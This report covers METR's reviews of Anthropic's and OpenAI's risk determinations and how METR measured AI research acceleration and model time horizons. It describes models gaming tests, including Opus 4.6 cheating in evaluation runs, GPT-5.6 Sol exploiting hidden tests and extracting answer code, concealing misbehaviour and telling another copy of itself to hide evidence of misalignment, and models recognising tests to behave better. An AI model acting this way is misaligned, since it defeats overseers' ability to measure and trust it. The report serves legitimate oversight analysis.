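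For future determinations, METR recommended a larger, more neutrally worded survey that records how long each respondent had used the model and what access they had. It also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient algorithms are becoming and how much a company spends on the inputs to AI research.

### The reviews on sabotage and misalignment

In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic had considered nine ways a model might cause harm, such as planting security holes in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It argued in part that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a harmful aim might not be a complex task, because a model could learn in training never to mention the aim, without needing to reason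 about it. A model could learn to recognise tests in the same way, and Anthropic's alignment tests would then reveal less than the company supposed.

METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, so METR's agreement gave less reassurance about stronger models. By then, Anthropic had addressed many of METR's earlier objections. The published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, compared with 6 and 17 in a previous version.

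METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major disagreements with the argument for it. The first was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them than elsewhere. METR already knew of misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had not caught. While measuring the time horizons of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for Opus 4.5. It warned that the comparison is rough because it had used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. METR was left "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

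METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The company again relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. METR thought better tests were still feasible and recommended building them. It also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident.

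Anthropic revised this report after seeing METR's comments, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when other stages of training could also produce dangerous goals. METR had at first only "mostly" agreed that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to create such goals, but it agreed fully after the revision. Both major disagreements remained. METR again tells readers to prefer its review of the original draft, where the weaknesses are easier to see.

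Anthropic's private answers sometimes reassured METR about the model but made it trust the report less. For example, Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less concerned about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

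By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026). The assessment covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, an objection METR had raised in both earlier reviews.

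METR's review of that case in October 2026 was much more limited than its first one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call it "relatively lightweight" and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the methodology that autumn but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's agreement deserves less weight than it did a year earlier, when METR had a checklist, written follow-up answers and at least one interview as evidence. The models were also more capable, and Model 2 had no record of public use to draw on.

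### The limits of working from the developer's document

A reviewer can find a missing premise or an overstated result in a document but has much more trouble finding facts that the developer left out. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability, so METR's conclusions depended on Anthropic answering in good faith.

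METR's reviews also depended on Anthropic getting its own facts right, and honest mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time. In March 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for overstating the survey result but repeated part of the error by writing that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones after the follow-up. By the May review, Anthropic had told METR that one of them had never directly answered. A reviewer with the original responses and messages could have caught the mistake in March.

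Anthropic could also redact METR's three reviews, from March, May and October 2026, or veto their publication. The only redaction in the three reviews was in March, when the description of a minor issue was reworded to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR said this did not affect any major conclusion.

Anthropic let METR disclose throughout the March and May reviews that they were under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish a review that called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests that it did not use the veto to suppress criticism. A reviewer might still soften its wording to avoid a veto, and readers could not tell. METR wanted to limit Anthropic to redactions in future, and by October Jurkovic and colleagues expected new terms for later work. That November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks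 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

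## METR's eleven-week check of Anthropic's AI research threshold

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace, so its models had not reached the AI research threshold. METR had begun an investigation at the company two days earlier. It finished on 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, estimating that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The estimate is uncertain enough that the company could be on either side of the threshold, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

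### What Anthropic claimed in August

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code going into its production codebases. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe AI had doubled the speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that these claims covered the period up to 15 July.

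Anthropic had also tested how well its models could stand in for its own researchers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. These percentages are hard to translate into a pace of research. The later Mythos model scored lower than the earlier one, so a gap of a few points may not mean much, and a model could improve a lot on such a test without the company's progress speeding up as much.

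However, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capabilities index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it the broad skills that the index measures.

Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it than in February, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best task-based tests had saturated. On 20 November, METR likewise described the model capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. If a developer can no longer learn much from testing individual models, it has to rely on its internal records of how fast its research is going.

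No rule required Anthropic to open the records to METR, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an external review of the August report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the company started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

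### What METR could see

In its earlier reviews, METR had mostly judged Anthropic's written arguments. This time it had enough data to make its own estimate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it received. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and figures for what its AI agents spent on them. It also shared the history of its algorithms' efficiency, its use of computing power for training, its headcount, and which staff had produced which advances. METR could see how much code the company and some research teams were writing, how much they spent running agents, what staff had said in internal surveys, and what research the models had done by themselves.

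METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed in advance on a wide scope for the interviews, but excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, collecting data, running analyses and commenting on METR's work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably saved METR from basic misreadings of the data. It also made METR partly dependent on the people whose field of work it was checking, which seems hard to avoid when the data comes from one company's internal systems.

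METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It could also publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment.

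### Two years of progress in one

The main evidence METR could publish came from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, METR's best estimate implies that it now rises by 19, with an interval of 15 to 28. A doubling would be 20 points a year, which is slightly above the best estimate and within the interval.

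In a broader judgement, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In the example, that range is 13 to 30 points a year. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to the scores. METR's wider range also has to allow for the chance that the index measures progress poorly.

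METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, almost every version still showed progress at around twice the old rate. So the result doesn't depend on a single model or choice of method, though any faults the benchmarks have in common would affect every version.

Before seeing the internal evidence, METR's team would have found a sharp acceleration in AI progress surprising. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so doubling the pace would probably require some other input to grow very fast. Afterward, most of the METR staff on the project thought the pace had roughly doubled, but they still disagreed.

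Other specialists had also underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had expected it to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After the report came out, he said he had been seriously wrong.

### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

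METR had scores for three such models. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* When a trend covers only about a year, the newest scores can change its slope a lot. In the example above, a trend based on released models might rise by 17 points over the year from October 2025. If an internal model finished training at the end of that year and scored 20 points above the starting level, including its score would make the trend steeper.

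Mowshowitz thinks the internal models' scores also rule out one disputed reading of the trend, that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Someone looking only at public models could still argue for that reading. The three internal models add only a little data, but they all come after the supposed jump, when a single jump and a change in pace would lead to different scores.

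This makes public comparisons between developers unreliable. Suppose two companies improve at the same pace, but one releases each model within weeks while the other keeps its best models for internal use. The second company will look slower on public scores. It may also get more research help from its models than the first, because its staff have better models than its customers do.

### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

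Anthropic's August determination could have been right at the time and out of date by October, because Models 3 and 4 had not finished training by 15 July. The October estimate alone therefore doesn't show that the determination was wrong.

METR also published a review of the risk report on 5 November, in which it addressed the August claim more directly. It found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold but judged the risk low. After comparing the public risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, was less tentative. She wrote that it looked as though Anthropic had crossed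 the line for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic had said publicly in August that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic's statement could therefore be accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2, and the difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

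In the table below, the earlier pace is again assumed to be 10 points a year. The table includes a lower estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who interpreted the same scores differently.

| Estimate | Multiple of earlier pace | Points a year | Compared with a doubling (20 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 | 14 | Below |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | 17 | Below |
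| METR, from the index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 19 (15 to 28) | Just below, but the interval includes it |
| METR, from Anthropic's private numbers | 1.97 | 19.7 | Just below |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (range 1.3 to 3) | About 20 (13 to 30) | About level, with a wide range either side |

Whether Anthropic counts as having crossed the threshold depends on who has to prove it, so more precise arithmetic would not settle the question. A developer that has to show it is below the threshold fails if the interval extends to 28 points, while one that has to act only once someone shows it is above can carry on if the interval starts at 15. Anthropic said it did not believe it had doubled its pace and METR said a crossing was plausible, but they could have reached those positions even if they agreed on every number.

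The result also depends on the baseline. METR used a single period, March 2024 to October 2025, instead of the two baselines in Anthropic's doubling test, and warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal year would have brought 12 points instead of 10, doubling would require 24 points, and 19 points would be only about 1.6 times the normal pace.

However, Anthropic's test also counts a doubling that the company expects. A company improving at 1.9 times its old rate, and still accelerating, can expect to reach double fairly soon. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and listed this among the reasons its estimate could be too low. A measured pace just under double the old rate is therefore weak evidence that the threshold has not been reached, unless the company also has reason to think the acceleration will stop.

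### Objections to the index

Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. In the example, a five-point jump plus steady growth of 14 points would also produce a 19-point gain in a year, but the next year would bring only 14 points unless there was another jump. Ord's figure lies outside METR's confidence interval, but this doesn't refute him, because he is questioning the assumption that a steeper line correctly describes the scores.

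METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR and Ord could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because Anthropic's total computing power might have grown at its usual rate while the company put an unusually large share of it into one model.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion and were just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR did say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This fairly answers the objection that METR relied too heavily on one graph, but it gives sceptics no new evidence to examine.

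The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's result. He expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced, which gives his agreement some weight. His check was only partial, because public data can't include the unreleased models that raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR said Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks. If Anthropic was catching up, some of its gains may have come from adopting methods that others had already found, which is easier than discovering new ones and doesn't require automated research.

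METR's biggest caveat may be that the index consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check. Such tasks, like coding problems with a known solution, are also easy to train on, so progress on them may have accelerated more than progress on messy, open-ended work. METR therefore limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. But the index could also miss real improvement. METR noted that models' scores on mathematics benchmarks had not accelerated much, even as AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

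### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it stressed that the figure was very uncertain. In the example, Anthropic gains 9 more points a year than before, so AI would account for about 7 of them. That would easily satisfy the part of Anthropic's test that requires automation to plausibly explain a substantial share of the doubling.

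Benzinga reported a different question, which was whether research moved twice as fast as it would have without AI. The answer to that question, based on the same figures, is different. Without AI's 7 points, Anthropic would still have gained about 12, so AI made progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This assumes that the contributions add up, which they may not. Even so, a company can come close to doubling its historical pace while getting much less than a doubling from AI.

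METR reached its estimate partly by considering other explanations. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted so long. The public report omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

The timing of the acceleration is some evidence that AI caused it, but not strong evidence. The acceleration seems to have started in October 2025, around when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. However, METR believed that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later, so the timing matches in the period when AI mattered least.

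Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. One researcher said promising directions had come from people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR saw early signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. The 26% figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the progress, because the tasks that people still do may matter most.

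### Why staff reports of a twelvefold gain count for little

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

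The gap exists partly because people change what they do when a tool makes some tasks faster. In May 2026, METR published an analysis that separated gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in the value of the work. For example, a researcher might use Claude to produce a set of charts in one hour instead of twelve, but never have made them by hand. She could honestly report a twelvefold gain on that task, though the charts might add very little to her research.

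METR's other studies also give reasons for caution. In a 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, though METR doubted that the increase was so large. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. The trial used early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence of how fast people at Anthropic worked in late 2026, but it is a good reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

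Measurements of output also need interpretation. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated the gain in a researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before, and found a gain of more than twofold in all of the several standard economic models he applied. Other METR staff disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the real gain is smaller. Even if Kwa was right about individual researchers, they still have to compete for the company's computing power to run their experiments.

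### What METR expected next

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments would significantly slow progress in the following 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and warned that its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more information. Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge how long the acceleration might last.

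METR therefore saw a significant risk that further progress would lead to still faster acceleration. This can be consistent with its view that the models in the August report posed low risk, because models that help researchers work faster may do little harm themselves but still shorten the time available to check later models.

### The dispute over the redactions

In METR's three earlier reviews of 2026, Anthropic had made only one small redaction. In this one, it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

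McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made "the right call". He argued that details about what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He added that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

His argument is convincing for descriptions of research methods. If METR had found that a particular training technique explained much of the acceleration, publishing that finding could help others accelerate. The argument is less convincing for the size of the acceleration, since knowing a growth rate doesn't show a rival how to achieve it. Yet METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some of those estimates may reveal methods indirectly,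 but outsiders can't tell which ones do.

The argument might have continued even if all the evidence had been published. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. But publication would have let other experts test METR's interpretation against their own. Without the redacted evidence, they can partly check the 1.9 figure but can hardly check the 80% figure.

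Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report worth having despite them. He also wanted the US Congress to see the full version and backed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would let someone other than METR and Anthropic read the evidence without giving it to rival developers, if Congress kept it confidential. Anthropic announced a separate arrangement on 15 October that gives six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and has narrower redaction terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

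### Anthropic's later determination

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with new safety and security steps.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and it answered in the stock market filing that Rodriguez reported, saying it had crossed the threshold. A company is legally liable for what it tells investors in such a filing, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to repeat "less than a factor of 2" once METR had published a figure so close to 2.

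The new determination does not show whether the August one was wrong. Anthropic may have crossed the threshold before 15 July, as METR found plausible, or only once it had Models 3 and 4 and could forecast what would follow them. An error in August would mean that Anthropic misjudged its position despite having all the internal data, which would be a reason to trust its next determination less.

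## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and the effect of scoring rules

METR needed Anthropic's internal records to judge how much the company's research had sped up. When it tests a single model before release, it has usually relied on the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

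### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first estimates how long its tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in 4 hours and another in 16, the task counts as 8 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

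The model then attempts each task six times. METR searches the runs for cheating with AI models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the runs it flags. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here P(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 instead gives the 80% horizon:

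$$h_{80} = h \times 2^{-1.386/\beta}$$

The 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, because at 80% the odds of success are four to one. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.7, the model should succeed on 67% of 8-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks. Its horizon falls from 16 hours at 50% reliability to about 4 hours at 80%.

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model may succeed reliably at some and fail reliably at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

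To place the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, 31 was too few. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR's best estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable.

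### Three scores from one set of runs

OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final Sol model, a "railfree" version of it, and access to the model's raw chain of thought (written reasoning). METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

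| How METR scored a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of what Sol could do.

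An invented example shows how the scoring rule changes the result. A model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 4 out of 10 if cheating counts as failure, 4 out of 7 if the tester discards those runs, and 7 out of 10 if cheating counts as success. The last column assumes that the curve passes exactly through each success rate and has the same slope as before (β = 0.7).

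| Scoring rule | Success rate at 16 hours | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating is failure | 40% | About 11 hours |
| Cheating runs discarded | 57% | About 21 hours |
| Cheating is success | 70% | About 37 hours |

The horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two. If a developer had set its threshold at a 16-hour horizon, whether the model had reached it would depend only on the scoring rule.

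The highest estimate in this example is about three and a half times the lowest, but Sol's highest was more than twenty times its lowest. Part of the reason is that some of the cheating happened on the tasks that mattered most, and discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. If a model cheats on every attempt at a task, its success rate is 0% when cheating counts as failure and 100% when it counts as success. If nearly all the longest tasks count as successes, few failures remain to show where the curve should fall, so the estimate runs far past the length of the longest task in the suite.

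Counting cheating as failure means assuming that the model would have failed without cheating, which probably underrates a model that takes a shortcut when it could have done the work. Discarding the runs with cheating means assuming that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in its honest attempts, which overrates a model that mostly cheats when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success means treating a loophole as equivalent to doing the task, even when the model has faked research results instead of doing the research.

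METR's standard rule therefore seems the best of the three for judging how useful a model would be in research. It is a poor guide to the most the model could do, because a developer might train the model not to cheat and find that it can do many of the tasks it had cheated on honestly. METR also thought that the prompts and the wording of the task instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could change the score without changing the model or the scoring rule.

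Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol's 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That is a fair comparison of the central estimates under METR's standard rule, but Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours lies within Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours, so either model could be well ahead of the other. Because METR published all three of Sol's results, readers can at least see how much the scoring rule changed the estimate.

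### What the test could say about OpenAI's threshold

METR still reached a conclusion about risk. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on benchmark scores OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

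METR's conclusion therefore relied partly on OpenAI's own numbers. The trend is independent of OpenAI, but it can't rule out a model that breaks the trend, which is what an evaluator would most want to detect. METR was probably still right, because full automation of research is a very high threshold and a model could be well ahead of its rivals without reaching it. The same evidence would be much weaker support for a determination about a model close to a threshold.

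OpenAI described its own testing of the GPT-5.6 models as its most extensive evaluation period yet, with human red teaming (people deliberately attacking the models and their safeguards) and large-scale automated tests. OpenAI later denied that fully autonomous self-improvement was happening, which agrees with METR's view of Sol. But METR didn't say whether Sol met the lower High threshold, which requires only a good assistant. A time horizon is a poor measure of that, since an assistant can be very useful even if it fails to finish long tasks alone. Tests of a single model also couldn't show whether OpenAI met its other sign of Critical, which is producing new generations of models much faster.

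OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published about the test. Both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential material, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

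METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI had caught and shared incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. It reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice worse behaviour, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to penalise the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought.

This argument works better for clumsy models than for careful ones. In one type of incident, Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw it reason about being in a test. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

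### How METR's tests had changed by November

In November 2025, seven months before the Sol evaluation, METR needed only one time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was under 6 hours, and METR judged the model a low-risk step up from GPT-5.

Instead of using a pass mark, evaluators can measure how much a model improves something for a given sum of money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the human only below that budget. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

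METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that people spent about $2,500 worth of work on each further 1% gain in training speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder reports expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. METR checked the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and found that they were noise. A graded score removes the need to choose between success and failure, but someone still has to decide which gains are real.

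METR used a constrained version of the speedrun in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, half of what the AEF-1 standard suggests an independent evaluation often needs, and set it five tasks. Another of the five, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests reasoning about concepts with a dataset of rated arguments. That reasoning is closer to the judgement a researcher needs when deciding whether an idea makes sense, but a rating is easier to dispute than whether a program runs.

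METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. These questions sound much like Anthropic's threshold, which also refers to "dramatic acceleration". But METR said its work was not meant to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 determined that the model was far from replacing the company's research staff, and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR had not set out to check the determination, so this is a weaker endorsement than it may sound. METR drafted the card's summary of its evaluation, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.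 At the time, METR was about halfway through its separate investigation of Anthropic's pace of development.

Of the 15 evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, only those on Sol and Opus 5.5 cover models from 2026. METR produced 12 of the 15 in partnership with a developer. It tested Sol and Opus 5.5 within three months, but a speedrun result and a time horizon have no common unit, so readers can't tell from the two reports which model would do more to speed up AI research.

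METR's *Progress Report* (2026), part of its wider work, says that where progress is easy to verify, AI agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its code. The agents did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent. A single time horizon based mostly on the first kind of task would not show that weakness.

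On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on public models and their relevance to faster AI research. The paper kept the time horizon as one of its measures and separately addressed how to estimate the difficulty of tasks and the time people need for them. Human times are harder to collect for longer tasks, because someone has to spend days or weeks on each attempt.

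### Naam's objection

The writer Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He uses companies' records of their own work to estimate the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, which is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

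Naam estimated those longer figures, which METR did not measure, using a rule of thumb that links a model's score on a general capabilities index to its time horizon, so some of the gap may come from the rule. Another part comes from METR timing skilled people who are new to the task. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even allowing for the full factor of ten, gaps of about four and three times would remain.

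METR had already conceded much of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score. In its studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole rather than scoring it with automatic tests. METR also says an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do 8 hours of an experienced professional's job. So METR and Naam both disagree mostly with people who read the chart as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers.

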